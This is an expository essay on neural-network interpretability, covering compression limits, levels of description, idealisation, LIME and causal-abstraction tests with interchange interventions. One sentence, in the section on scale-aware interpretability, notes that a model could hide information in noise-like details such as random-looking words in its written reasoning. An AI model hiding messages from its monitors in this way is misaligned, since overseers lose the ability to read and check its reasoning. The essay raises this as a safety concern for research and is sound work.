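A network's training recipe also complicates the use of Kolmogorov complexity, because the code, data and random starting values together determine the weights and so describe the trained network exactly. For an image network this description is long, because it includes all the images. But a Go network that learns only by playing against itself needs no outside data, so a few pages of code and a short random seed can describe it exactly. An even shorter program could play Go perfectly by searching every possible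 continuation, but choosing its first move would take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

Go is simple by this measure, but Lillicrap and Kording want a short description that also produces answers quickly. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, which Suzuki and Wang list as a limitation of their work. The theorems therefore do not rule out a short exact description of the self-taught Go network, but the existing one is a procedure for building the network and doesn't explain how it chooses a move. Learning that would require running the code and then studying the weights.

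Lillicrap and Kording accept that people may one day understand a network trained to recognise images, but suggest that researchers might also look for a proof that such understanding is impossible.

### Leaving things out without being wrong

Both theorems concern accounts that reproduce all of a model's behaviour. If the model is complex enough, a short account has to leave something out, but it need not contain anything false. Rudin uses "wrong" to cover both omission and falsehood. Sarkar separates them for models in general, calling a model incomplete if it lacks some feature of the thing it describes and incorrect if it asserts that the feature is absent.

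A local interpretation can be exactly right if it states which inputs it covers. In a white paper, Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019) give the example of a model that predicts default for all 500 people with less than five years of credit history. That description is true however complicated the model's treatment of everyone else may be. They call it a "summary-explanation", to avoid suggesting that it explains the whole model.

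For most functions, counting also limits how much a short true statement can convey. Identifying one of the 2¹⁰²⁴ yes-or-no functions of ten binary inputs usually takes about 1,024 bits, but a shorter statement can rule out many of them. "The answer is no whenever the first input is 0" gives 512 of a function's 1,024 answers. It can do this because the function has a pattern. Fewer than one function in a million has a true description of up to 100 bits that reduces the number of possibilities by a factor of 2¹²¹ or more. For a typical random function, 100 bits of text therefore convey little more than 100 bits of information about its answers.

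Another way to keep an account short is to describe a procedure and point to the facts it uses. A network might store the birthplaces of 10,000 people, each born in one of 1,000 towns. If the birthplaces follow no pattern, an exact description of them needs about 100,000 bits, or 14,000 characters. An account could instead read, "The network identifies the person, finds that person's entry in its third layer and outputs the town." If the network works this way, the account is correct for every input and matches the steps inside. Anyone who wants a particular birthplace can look it up in the network. People would therefore use this account alongside the network, whereas Rudin assumes that a faithful explanation would replace the model.

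How much this helps with real networks depends on what their weights contain. If the weights mostly hold facts, like those about balloons, and a few shared procedures retrieve them, an account can leave out the facts and still describe how the network works. If Lillicrap and Kording are right about Go, the part that is hard to shorten includes the rules for choosing a move, so an account without most of those rules would be missing most of the procedure. Researchers have to examine the networks to find out which case applies, because it can't be determined from the theorems.

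An account that covers every input with a small average error can leave out more than the size of the error suggests. *Faithful to What?* reports that simple substitutes for a network can match its predictions closely and still fail to reproduce its advantage over simpler models. Suppose a simple rule is right in 95 cases out of 100 and a network in 99. The rule agrees with the network in at least 94 cases, so someone might accept it as an account of the network, even though it has none of the extra accuracy that made the network worth using.

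Falsehoods in an account may not always count against it. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* draws on philosophical work about scientific understanding to defend explanation models that are simpler than the systems they explain.

### Finding a short account

A short account may exist without anyone being able to find it. No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every function. If one could, a short program could use it to search through all functions in order, stop at the first one with a complexity above a million bits, and compute that function. The program would be a short description of a function that has none, which is a contradiction. Researchers can show that a short account exists by writing one, but failing to find one does not show that none exists.

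Even checking an account can be hard. For any logical formula, someone can build a network that outputs 1 when its inputs make the formula true and 0 otherwise. The account "This network always outputs 0" is correct only if no inputs make the formula true. A method that could quickly check this account for every formula would prove that P = NP, which means roughly that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but nobody has settled the question.

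In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied the search for *circuits*, subsets of a network's parts that carry out one behaviour. They proved that many versions of this search are NP-hard, so no method can complete them quickly for every network unless P = NP. These results concern the hardest cases, and training may produce easier ones. For some small networks, researchers have used an account of the networks' internal steps to prove a minimum level for their accuracy.

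## Choosing the level of description and what to leave out

A short account of a large network has to leave things out. Writers usually pick a level of description and ignore the details below it. Biologists describe the heart as a pump without listing its molecules, and programmers describe software without mentioning voltages. It is less certain that a trained network has such a level, because nobody designed one.

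### Three levels for one network

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which people can understand a machine that processes information. The absolute-value network, which turns −3 into 3 and leaves 3 as it is, has a short description at each level:

- The *computational* level covers what the machine computes and why. The network outputs a number's distance from zero.
- The *algorithmic* level covers how the machine represents its inputs and what steps it takes. One neuron holds the positive part of the number, another holds the negative part with its sign reversed, and the output is their sum.
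- The *implementation* level covers what carries out the steps. Here it includes the weights, the individual multiplications and additions, and the chip that performs them.

Suppose a network computes a number's absolute value without squaring it. The explanation "square the number and take the positive root" would give the right output but describe the wrong algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore assess explanatory faithfulness at the algorithmic level.

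They also point out that researchers know essentially everything about a network's implementation level. A physicist in the same position could see and move any particle in the universe. The numbers at this level determine everything else about the network, but knowing them all does not reveal the algorithm.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless the conjecture is true. It rests on two assumptions, either of which could be false: that such a network has an accurate description, at a level between its goal and its arithmetic, that is simpler than the arithmetic, and that people can grasp the concepts this description uses.

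### The Donkey Kong transistor

Studying a machine whose higher levels people already understand helps show how much a researcher can learn from complete low-level data. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. An early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 transistors and their connections, and written a simulator accurate enough to run games.

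Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as a brain whose three behaviours were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They recorded ten seconds of each game starting up, with nobody playing. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, covering the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. They then applied standard neuroscience methods.

One method was to damage one transistor at a time, by forcing it to stay on, and check whether each game still drew its first picture.

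| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) By the usual reasoning, some of the 186 transistors that stopped only one game when disabled would be "Donkey Kong transistors" and others "Space Invaders transistors". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors help carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that any program can use. If only one of the three games needs a certain operation while starting up, disabling a transistor involved in it stops only that game, though a fourth game might need the same transistor.

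The other methods also found patterns that said little about how the chip works:

- Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. None of the five that Jonas and Kording display has a direct role in setting that brightness.
- An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, though the chip has only one physical type.
- Average activity in different regions showed rhythms like those in brain recordings. They were by-products of the computation.
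- A statistical test of which regions influence which correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. It missed the influence in the other direction.
- A method that reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real, but knowing about them does not explain how the chip processes information.

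Electrical engineering students learn a much better account. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and turns on the parts it needs, such as those that add the numbers in two registers. It stores the result and fetches the next instruction. This account hardly mentions transistors. It works because it groups them into registers, adders and decoders, whose outputs depend on their inputs in known ways. The experiment went wrong because it linked transistors directly to games.

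The chip result is less worrying for neural networks in one respect, because researchers can choose a network's inputs. Jonas and Kording had only three complicated behaviours to work with, and they say they would have learned more from damaging transistors if they could have made the chip repeat one operation. Researchers can do something like this with a network. The result is more worrying in another respect, because nobody has a designer's diagram of a trained network. Jonas and Kording knew what a good answer looked like, and they suggest that someone who knew the chip had adders could have searched for them. Without that knowledge, researchers who find a "French neuron" may not learn that it resembles a Donkey Kong transistor until they test a new kind of input.

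### Rules and approximations

Cognitive scientists argued in the 1980s about what the middle level of a network would look like. They called networks connectionist models and were interested in them as models of the mind. The traditional view was that thinking consists of applying rules to symbols, much as a computer program does.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, says connectionist networks are best described at a level between everyday concepts and nerve cells. A network represents a concept through the activity of many units, each standing for a finer feature, whereas the traditional theory uses one symbol. It also performs many small numerical operations to do what the traditional theory treats as a single step, such as fetching an item from memory.

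The kind of rule differs too. Smolensky contrasts *hard rules*, which always apply, with *soft constraints*, which add evidence that other evidence can outweigh. Soft constraints can produce behaviour that looks as if it follows a hard rule. Suppose a network chooses between "is" and "are" by adding up votes for singular and plural. The subject of the sentence gets three votes and every other noun gets one. For "The key to the cabinets", the network chooses "is" by three votes to one. The rule "the verb agrees with the subject" predicts the network's choice for most sentences. But if a singular subject comes with four plural nouns, the network chooses "are" by four votes to three. In Smolensky's view, descriptions in terms of concepts and rules are approximations of this kind.

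Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, defend the traditional view that thinking is a symbolic process. They argue that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. A system of symbols explains this easily, because rearranging the parts of one thought produces the other. They conclude that if the mind is a network at all, the network only runs a symbolic process, as transistors run a program.

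They add that the world has causal structure at many levels, from quarks to galaxies, and that the level relevant to thinking is the one where states represent something. Smolensky's fine features also represent things, so they think the theory still uses representations and only "slices" them thinner. They note that traditional theories of speech sounds and vision had long used features smaller than concepts.

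The two views disagree about how to explain a network's mistakes. If a network merely runs a symbolic process, an accurate account of that process is exact at its own level, and any departure from it is a malfunction. For example, small differences in voltage do not change the result when a working chip adds two numbers. In the voting network, however, the same process gives the wrong verb after four plural nouns and the right verb elsewhere. Someone who knows the votes can therefore predict mistakes that the rule alone would not reveal.

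As with the square-root account of the absolute-value network, a rule about symbols can match every output and still misdescribe the steps. Suppose a later layer of the colour network rotates the whole plane of arrows by 120 degrees. Red becomes green, green becomes blue and blue becomes red, in the right amounts for any mixture. "Replace each colour with the next one" describes the result exactly, but the layer performs a single rotation on two numbers, without picking out any colour to replace.

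Smolensky's position also needs a qualification, because an account in everyday concepts can be exact. Colour words and simple arithmetic can describe the colour network exactly. But such accounts grow quickly. A layer that stores 10,000 features as directions has about 50 million pairs of features that might interfere with each other. A readable account has to leave out most of these pairs, so in practice it is approximate.

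In the draft commentary *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, even McCarthy (1987), a pioneer of symbolic AI, found a level between symbols and nerve cells plausible enough to explore. He was even more interested in Smolensky's conjecture that the symbolic level is not self-sufficient, especially where intuition matters.

At the time, Smolensky thought it "far from clear" whether networks could perform high-level cognitive tasks. Large language models now perform such tasks, but we can't tell from this which of the two views is right, since a network could produce good sentences by either kind of process. Smolensky's other reservation, that such networks are hard to analyse for high-level properties, still largely holds.

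### Patterns with mistakes in them

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in his 1991 essay *Real Patterns* that descriptions in everyday concepts can be approximate and still describe something real. His example is a picture of black and white bars in which some of the dots have the wrong colour. Strictly speaking, the description "black and white bars" is false, but it would be odd to deny that the bars are there.

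Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every data point. Such a description can name the pattern and then list the exceptions. For a picture of 900 dots, a full list takes 900 bits. If 9 dots don't fit the pattern, listing them takes only about 70 bits. If a quarter of the dots don't fit, listing them takes about 730 bits, so naming the pattern still saves some space. If half the dots don't fit, in random places, naming the pattern saves nothing, so it is no longer real by Dennett's test.

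Two people can describe the same picture differently. One might prefer a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a complicated pattern with few. Dennett held that both patterns can be real and that there may be no further fact about which is right. His main concern was beliefs and desires, which people use to predict each other fairly well without knowing anything about nerve cells.

By this standard, "The verb agrees with the subject" describes a real pattern in the voting network, despite its mistakes. But the standard is low, since the link between certain transistors and Donkey Kong also counts as a real pattern. It shortens a table of which transistors stop which games. The error is treating it as an account of what those transistors do. Dennett's argument therefore supports approximate accounts in general, but anyone who proposes one still has to say which data it describes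 and how many exceptions it has.

### A temperature for networks

Physics offers an encouraging example of a middle level of description. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, too many for anyone to list their speeds, but a few quantities, including temperature and pressure, are enough to predict how the air will behave in a pump or a tyre. Temperature reflects the average energy of the molecules' motion, and with so many molecules, chance variation changes that average by less than one part in 100 billion. Perhaps a few well-chosen quantities could summarise a network in the same way.

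Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a brain can be summarized the way a gas can, because atoms are interchangeable and brain cells may not be. An atom in a gas also soon loses all trace of its past, while a brain cell's connections can reflect experiences going back to birth. A network's weights likewise reflect its training. Lillicrap and Kording accept that an approximate middle-level account might help predict something fairly simple, such as eye movements, but they don't expect a compact account to work for tasks in which the world itself has no compact description.

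Their objection is easy to check in the colour network. Swapping two molecules of the same kind makes no difference to a gas. The network stores green with weights of −0.5 for neuron A and 0.87 for neuron B. Swapping these weights leaves the average and spread of all the weights unchanged, but the network then responds to full green with a red output of 0.87 and a green output of zero. Any useful summary of the network must therefore record which connection each weight belongs to.

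This rules out summaries that treat weights like molecules, but other kinds remain possible. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose borrowing from *renormalisation*, a set of methods physicists use to find which small details affect large-scale measurements. A physicist first averages out the finest details, then adjusts the remaining quantities so that the simpler description still predicts the measurements correctly. Repeating these two steps shows which details matter more at each larger scale and which matter less.

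In physics, distance or energy usually determines what counts as a fine detail. Greenspan and colleagues consider several candidates for a similar scale in neural networks. A language model keeps track of topic and tone over long passages but handles grammar from word to word, so the length of text might serve as a scale. Image generators that start from noise settle the overall composition first and the textures later, so the amount of noise might also serve. If a single natural scale exists, the researchers expect it to combine several of these candidates.

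They most want *separation of scales*, which means that small details can vary without noticeably changing the large-scale behaviour. This would make it possible to guarantee that no change in the omitted details will alter a chosen measurement by more than a stated amount. They argue that current interpretability tools cannot guarantee anything about what the tools miss. This matters for safety because a model could hide information in details that look like noise, such as apparently random words in its written reasoning.

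Not every system has this property, and a poor choice of summary can lose it. Greenspan and colleagues give the example of a standard model of a magnet, a grid of sites that each point up or down. Removing some sites in the most obvious way gives an exact description of the rest, but in that description distant sites affect each other directly. Deleting those long-range effects makes the description simple again but inexact.

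There is some reason to expect networks to be harder to describe at separate scales than gases. In a comment on his blog post *Dmitry's Koan*, Dmitry Vaintrob observes that different physical forces matter at temperatures many orders of magnitude apart, so a physicist can heat a substance until one kind of structure breaks up and another survives. He doubts that the behaviours of an AI system separate so cleanly, though some simple circuits might. Greenspan and colleagues, who include Vaintrob, expect to prove separation of scales in toy models before realistic ones.

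The gas analogy is therefore more useful as a standard for judging summaries of a network than as a prediction that good ones exist. Temperature is a good summary because physicists can calculate how little the omitted details matter. Someone who proposes a similar summary of a network needs a comparable calculation, or at least experiments that change the omitted details and measure the effect.

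### Useful falsehoods

The accounts that have worked best so far have mostly left things out. Scientists also use *idealisations*, which are deliberate falsehoods that make a description easier to understand or use.

"Each colour has its own direction" is true of the colour network, though it leaves out the angles between the directions. "The three directions are at right angles to each other" is an idealisation. It is false, because three directions at right angles to each other do not fit in a plane, but it could still help a reader who only needs to know what happens to one colour at a time. A writer can fix an omission by adding to the account, but correcting an idealisation means withdrawing a statement already made.

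The philosophers Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik argue that idealisations contribute to scientific understanding. One of Elgin's examples is the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature. The law treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up almost no space and do not attract each other, though no such molecules exist. The van der Waals equation is more accurate because it accounts for the molecules' size and attraction, but the ideal gas law works well in many conditions, and students who learn it understand something about gases.

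Potochnik discusses a more extreme case. Vampire bats that have fed share blood with bats that have not. To explain how this could evolve, biologists use a model in which two individuals repeatedly choose whether to help each other. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces without sex. Population size and sexual reproduction affect evolution in real bats, but including them would obscure the pattern of interest, that returning favours is beneficial in the long run.

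Fleisher applies these ideas to AI in *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI*. Fleisher agrees with Rudin and other critics that an explanation written after training works differently from the network and sometimes makes different predictions, but argues that it can still provide a good deal of understanding. The ideal gas law also misdescribes how a gas works and sometimes makes wrong predictions, yet it helps us understand gases.

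Fleisher's main example is LIME, a method for explaining a single decision. To explain why a network labelled a picture "cat", LIME makes many copies of the picture with different regions greyed out and has the network label each one. It then fits a simple formula that adds up a contribution from each region, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. The user sees the regions with the largest contributions.

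Fleisher sees LIME's formula as an idealisation with three benefits. It is simple enough to understand, it indicates which regions made no important difference by setting their contribution to zero, and it focuses on small changes to the input, which are often the ones people care about. For instance, a rejected loan applicant may learn more from the effect of a slightly higher income than from the effect of a completely different credit history. LIME can also reveal facts about a network even though its formula is false. In one case, it showed that a network was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

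Setting something to zero is informative only if it makes no difference, and one apparently has to know that beforehand. Physicists know when they can ignore the attraction between molecules because they have measured gases in many conditions and have a better equation to compare with. People use LIME because they do not understand the network, so they lack this kind of knowledge.

The colour network shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the input is full green, and someone asks what affects the red output. Slightly more or less of any colour leaves that output at zero, so a method that tries only small changes will show no effect from any colour, including red. But increasing red past half strength raises the output, which reaches 0.5 at full red. Saying that red makes no difference is therefore badly wrong unless the claim is limited to small changes.

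Fleisher replies that scientists are in much the same position. They know about the climate or the evolution of bats only through models, and they trust a model because it predicts well and has other scientific virtues, not because they have compared it with a complete description. Fleisher holds explanations of AI to the same standard but concedes that many may not meet it yet, because different methods often disagree about which features mattered for the same decision, and adversaries can fool some of the methods.

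The reply is a convincing defence of idealisation in general. In one respect, researchers who study networks are even better off than biologists, because they can restore whatever an account left out, rerun the network and see whether the prediction changes. But they cannot test every possible input, so even when an omission makes no difference in their tests, they can rarely be sure that it never will. A LIME explanation also identifies only which parts of the input made a difference. Even a very good one does not describe the steps inside the network, and an idealised account of those steps would need its own tests.

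### What is there and what works

Some researchers set aside the question of whether an account describes what is inside a network. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a move towards "pragmatic interpretability", whose proponents judge methods by measurable results on practical tasks and give up on explaining behaviour through a model's internals. On this view, a description that helps people find faults would be good enough, whether or not it matches the network's actual steps.

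Joshi and colleagues see the appeal of this approach but argue that researchers also need to know when a success will carry over to new conditions. In their view, evidence narrows the possibilities to a class of explanations that fit equally well, not necessarily to one true description. How small that class becomes depends on what researchers can do to the system. For example, a magnetised iron filing and an unmagnetised one look and weigh the same, and only someone with a magnet can tell them apart.

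The same holds for concepts in a language model. If all the positive reviews in the data are about films and all the negative ones are about restaurants, nobody can tell from those data whether a direction in the network represents the writer's opinion or the subject of the review. Both labels fit equally well until the data include a positive review of a restaurant.

This suggests that describing what is real can also be more useful. Labeling certain transistors "Donkey Kong transistors" helps predict which of three games will fail, but may not help with a fourth. Describing a transistor as part of an adder remains useful because that role does not depend on the game. Likewise, an account of a network's actual steps should remain useful across more changes of input and purpose than one that only fits past results. Someone who needs an account for a single narrow task may reasonably not care.

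### How precise an account has to be

Once we choose a level, we still have to decide how closely an account at that level must fit the network. Two extreme cases in *Dmitry's Koan* illustrate Vaintrob's maxim that people only ever interpret a network at a given scale of precision.

An extremely imprecise explanation of a language model with 80 billion weights could be a table of which word tends to follow the previous two or three. Vaintrob says such a table accounts for almost all of the model's improvement over an untrained network. But the table predicts text worse than GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, or even much smaller models.

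The table can account for most of the model's improvement in loss and still leave out most of what makes the model worth explaining, because loss, the usual measure of error, rises by only 1 bit each time the probability of the right word halves. Suppose the average loss per word is 16 bits for an untrained network, 5 bits for the table and 3 bits for the full model. The table then accounts for 11 of the 13 bits of improvement, or 85 per cent. But the remaining 2 bits mean that the full model typically gives the right word four times the probability that the table does. Over a passage of 100 words, the factor is about 10⁶⁰.

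A fully precise account would have to explain every accident of training. Networks learn from a limited sample of noisy data, in a partly random order, and their simple parts can often only approximate the smooth functions that a mathematical account would use. Vaintrob thinks it is absurd to demand an explanation of all this noise, and is suspicious of any account that makes no allowance for imprecision.

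An account of everything that helps a network would have to include individual training examples, because a network can use spare capacity to memorise them and each one helps a little. Testing on new text does not completely exclude them, since memorising a line from an obscure story also helps with new text if fans have copied the line onto several dozen web pages. Vaintrob imagines fan fiction about humanoid cat pirates, and suggests that a sensible account would include only the fact that the network stores some quotations of this sort. There is a continuous range from a single memorised line to general knowledge about Paris, so an author has to decide where to stop.

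Vaintrob proposes making that decision explicit. Researchers can take weaker versions of a network, such as copies saved earlier in training, and measure the loss of each. They then repeat an interpretability experiment on the version whose loss matches the precision they want. If a finding also holds in a much weaker version, it probably does not depend on memorised details.

Average loss can still hide rare mistakes. Suppose a model behaves differently on one word in ten million, and an account that ignores this gives a loss 20 bits too high on that word. The account's average loss rises by only 0.000002 bits per word. Choosing the precision therefore has to include specifying the inputs on which the account must never be wrong.

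## Testing an account by intervening inside the network

An account of a network's steps implies what would happen if one of those steps changed. If a neuron holds the sum of two numbers and later layers use that sum, changing the neuron's value should change the answer by a known amount. Researchers can check this directly, because they can set any activation to any value, let the network finish and read the output. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) contrast this with the study of weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure and change the small parts so precisely.

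Reading activations without changing them gives weaker evidence than intervening does. Researchers often train a *probe*, a small model that predicts some quantity from a layer's activations. But suppose a neuron holds the sum of two numbers and every weight leading out of it is zero. A probe could still predict the sum from that neuron, even though the neuron has no effect on the network's output.

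Joshi and colleagues distinguish kinds of evidence using the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer, information about refusal is available there. If changing the layer makes refusals more or less common, the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that this layer is the mechanism of refusal, or that the same change will work on a new kind of prompt. Finding a change that would have made the model refuse one prompt supports a claim only about that run.

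### Two ways to add three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain their method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. Suppose the network always gives the right total. It might work in either of these ways:

- *Left-first*: add a and b, then add c.
- *Right-first*: add b and c, then add a.

Both accounts predict the right total for every input, so distinguishing them requires more than testing outputs. One method is an *interchange intervention*. The researcher runs the network on one input, the *source*, and records the activation where the account locates the intermediate sum. The researcher then runs the network on another input, the *base*, but substitutes the recorded activation at that place before letting the network finish. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 7), the two accounts predict different totals.

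| | Left-first | Right-first |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate sum from the source | 4 + 5 = 9 | 5 + 7 = 12 |
| Number still to add from the base | 3 | 1 |
| Predicted output after the swap | 12 | 13 |

An output of 12 supports the left-first account, and an output of 13 supports the right-first one. Any other output counts against both accounts, or against the claim about where the network holds the sum.

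The source has to be chosen with care, because some sources lead both accounts to predict the same output. Geiger and colleagues (2021) use (4, 5, 6), for which both predict 12. The predictions match whenever a and c differ between base and source by the same amount. If all the numbers are drawn at random from 1 to 10, this happens for 6.7 per cent of pairs. A network that adds left-first would agree with the right-first account on every ordinary input, but on only about 7 per cent of swaps at the place that holds a + b.

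### What counts as a match

*Causal abstraction* turns this test into a general definition. The first step is to write the account as a small causal model, which is a set of named variables with a rule for calculating each one from the others. The left-first account has inputs a, b and c, an intermediate variable S = a + b, and the output S + c. Intervening on S means replacing the value its rule gives with some other value.

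The second step is an *alignment* between the network and the account. For each variable, the researcher chooses a group of neurons and a rule for translating their activations into a value of that variable. The groups cannot overlap, and the account does not cover any neurons outside them.

The third step is to compare two routes from a change in the network to a result in the account:

translation of (network after the change) = account after (translation of the change)

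A researcher can test an account by comparing the results of two methods. The first is to change some activations, run the network and translate the outcome into the account's terms. The second is to translate the change first and then run the account. The account is a causal abstraction of the network if both methods give the same result for every change that has a translation. Such an account can leave out most of the network's detail and still be exact about what remains.

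An account can look right and still fail this test. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x and y. Three neurons hold x − y, y − x and x + y, with any negative value replaced by zero, and the output is half their sum. They simplify this to "check whether x is at least as large as y, then output x if it is and y if it isn't", and present the result as an abstraction of the network.

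That account always gives the right output, but it fails a swap. With base (2, 5) and source (9, 1), the swap sets the first two neurons to the source's values, 8 and 0, and leaves the third at the base's value, 7. The network then outputs half their sum, 7.5. Under the account, the swap carries over only the answer "yes, x is larger", so the predicted output is the base's x, 2. This prediction is wrong because the network also passes on the size of the difference. The account "add half the difference to half the sum" would have predicted 7.5.

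Exact matches are rare, so researchers usually report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the fraction of swaps after which the network gives the output the account predicts. Geiger and colleagues treat this score as one option among many. Researchers must choose which interventions to try and how often, how to measure a mismatch, and whether to report the average or the worst case.

### Swapping directions

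Networks often store features along directions that don't line up with single neurons, so swapping one neuron's value mixes the features up. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons store the inputs along axes tilted by 20 degrees. For the input (0, 1) they hold 0.34 and 0.94, and for (1, 1) they hold 1.28 and 0.60.

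Suppose a researcher wants to change only the first input, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Copying the first neuron's value from the source run into the base run gives 1.28 and 0.94, a combination that no input produces, and the network outputs 0. If the researcher instead undoes the tilt, replaces the first coordinate with the source's, and reapplies the tilt, the neurons hold 1.28 and 0.60 and the network correctly outputs 1.

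Nobody knows the right rotation for a large network in advance. A method called *distributed alignment search* finds one by adjusting a rotation until the results of the swaps match the account's predictions as often as possible. Researchers then score that rotation on new pairs of inputs.

Geiger and colleagues' 2021 study, which predates this method, swapped whole activations. It tested networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contained several words like "every", "no" and "not". A network based on the language model BERT got 88 per cent of new examples right, and its internal steps partly matched an account taken from logic. A weaker network got 46 per cent right and showed no such match. Geiger and colleagues offered this as evidence against the view, which they associate with Lillicrap and Kording, that we cannot find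 high-level causal explanations of complex networks, but a partial match supports a more modest conclusion.

### Partial scores in GPT-2

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the three-number test on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers. They trained the model until it added three numbers between 1 and 10 without mistakes. Then they looked in every layer for each number, the sum of each pair, and the total.

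Up to layer 4, the model still held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it held only the total. In between, left-first was the most accurate of the three accounts that add a pair first, probably because GPT-2 works from left to right and has no access to c when it processes b. But left-first was only partly accurate, and the model seemed to hold different quantities for different inputs.

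The account "the network calculates the total and outputs it" scored perfectly in every layer. If a swap carries over everything that affects the answer, the network outputs the source's total, as this account predicts. The account passes because it specifies no intermediate steps, so a perfect score means little without a measure of how much an account specifies.

Pîslar and colleagues measure an account's *strength* as the fraction of inputs for which it describes an intermediate step. They also combine accounts, using different ones for different inputs and the trivial account for the rest. In a second task, GPT-2 evaluated logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. One combination covered 88 per cent of the inputs, and every swap succeeded. Each account in it covered less than half of the inputs on its own.

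The combined accounts are more faithful but may be harder to read. Pîslar and colleagues' procedure assigns inputs to accounts according to which swaps succeeded, so it produces a list of inputs rather than a readable rule such as "left-first when a is at most 3". A list of several hundred number triples is closer to a table of exceptions, and it could grow as quickly as the number of inputs.

### When the translation does the work

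The alignment includes a translation rule, and the definition does not limit how complicated that rule may be. An account can therefore pass every interchange intervention while misdescribing the network's steps. The account "square the number and take the positive root" does this for the absolute-value network, which adds the values of two neurons.

The researcher can treat the two neurons together as the place that holds the square, and translate their values by adding them and squaring the sum. For −3 the neurons hold 0 and 3, which translates to 9, as the account requires. If the researcher swaps in the values from an input of 5, the network outputs 5, and so does the account when given 25 in place of 9. The outputs match even though only the translation does any squaring. The test can establish what information a group of neurons holds and how the network uses it, but not the form in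 which the network stores it.

A more complicated translation can do much more. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on its complexity, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
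- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the right output for every input.

Roughly, the proof works because the translation can act as a lookup table. Every input produces a different activation, so the translation can map each activation back to its input and calculate any variable of the algorithm from it. After a swap, it can supply an activation that makes the network produce the output the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting.

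The result depends heavily on the assumption that no two inputs share an activation. Suppose a layer of the adding network holds only a + b and c. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) then produce the same activation, although b + c is 5 for one and 4 for the other. No translation, however complicated, can recover b + c from that layer, so the right-first account fails there. The test can therefore still reject accounts when a network discards information. But Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, untrained transformers almost certainly discard none, and argue that trained networks come close to this in practice.

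Sutter and colleagues' experiments went beyond their theorem, to networks that cannot do the task at all. One task was to complete sentences like "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave a coin to", where the right answer is "Ann". The account has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested it on Pythia, a family of language models, using models with 31 million to 410 million weights. When they used a small neural network as a flexible translation, the account scored 100 per cent on untrained models of every size.

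An untrained model contains no method for completing these sentences, so the translation must have learned the task. The same thing happened with a small network meant to take two pairs of items and judge whether the items match within both pairs or within neither. Before the network had any training, the most flexible translation reached over 80 per cent accuracy, compared with about 50 for guessing. Once the network was trained, simple rotations worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results. With flexible translations, the difference between layers disappeared.

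Limiting the translation to rotations is the obvious remedy. For the largest Pythia model, rotations came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. But the restriction to rotations assumes that networks store features as directions, so a test that uses it cannot check that assumption. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some features are stored in other ways. They find the results with rotations intuitively more convincing but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may do part of the task.

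Another remedy is to test the translation on unfamiliar material. Sutter and colleagues found that the flexible translation worked well on new sentences with familiar names, but failed when the names in the test differed from those used in training. Such tests favour translations that generalise, provided the researcher knows which kinds of novelty to try.

### Forty-five thousand accounts of one small network

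Many accounts can fit the same network even when the translations are simple. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in several ways, such as "either input but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

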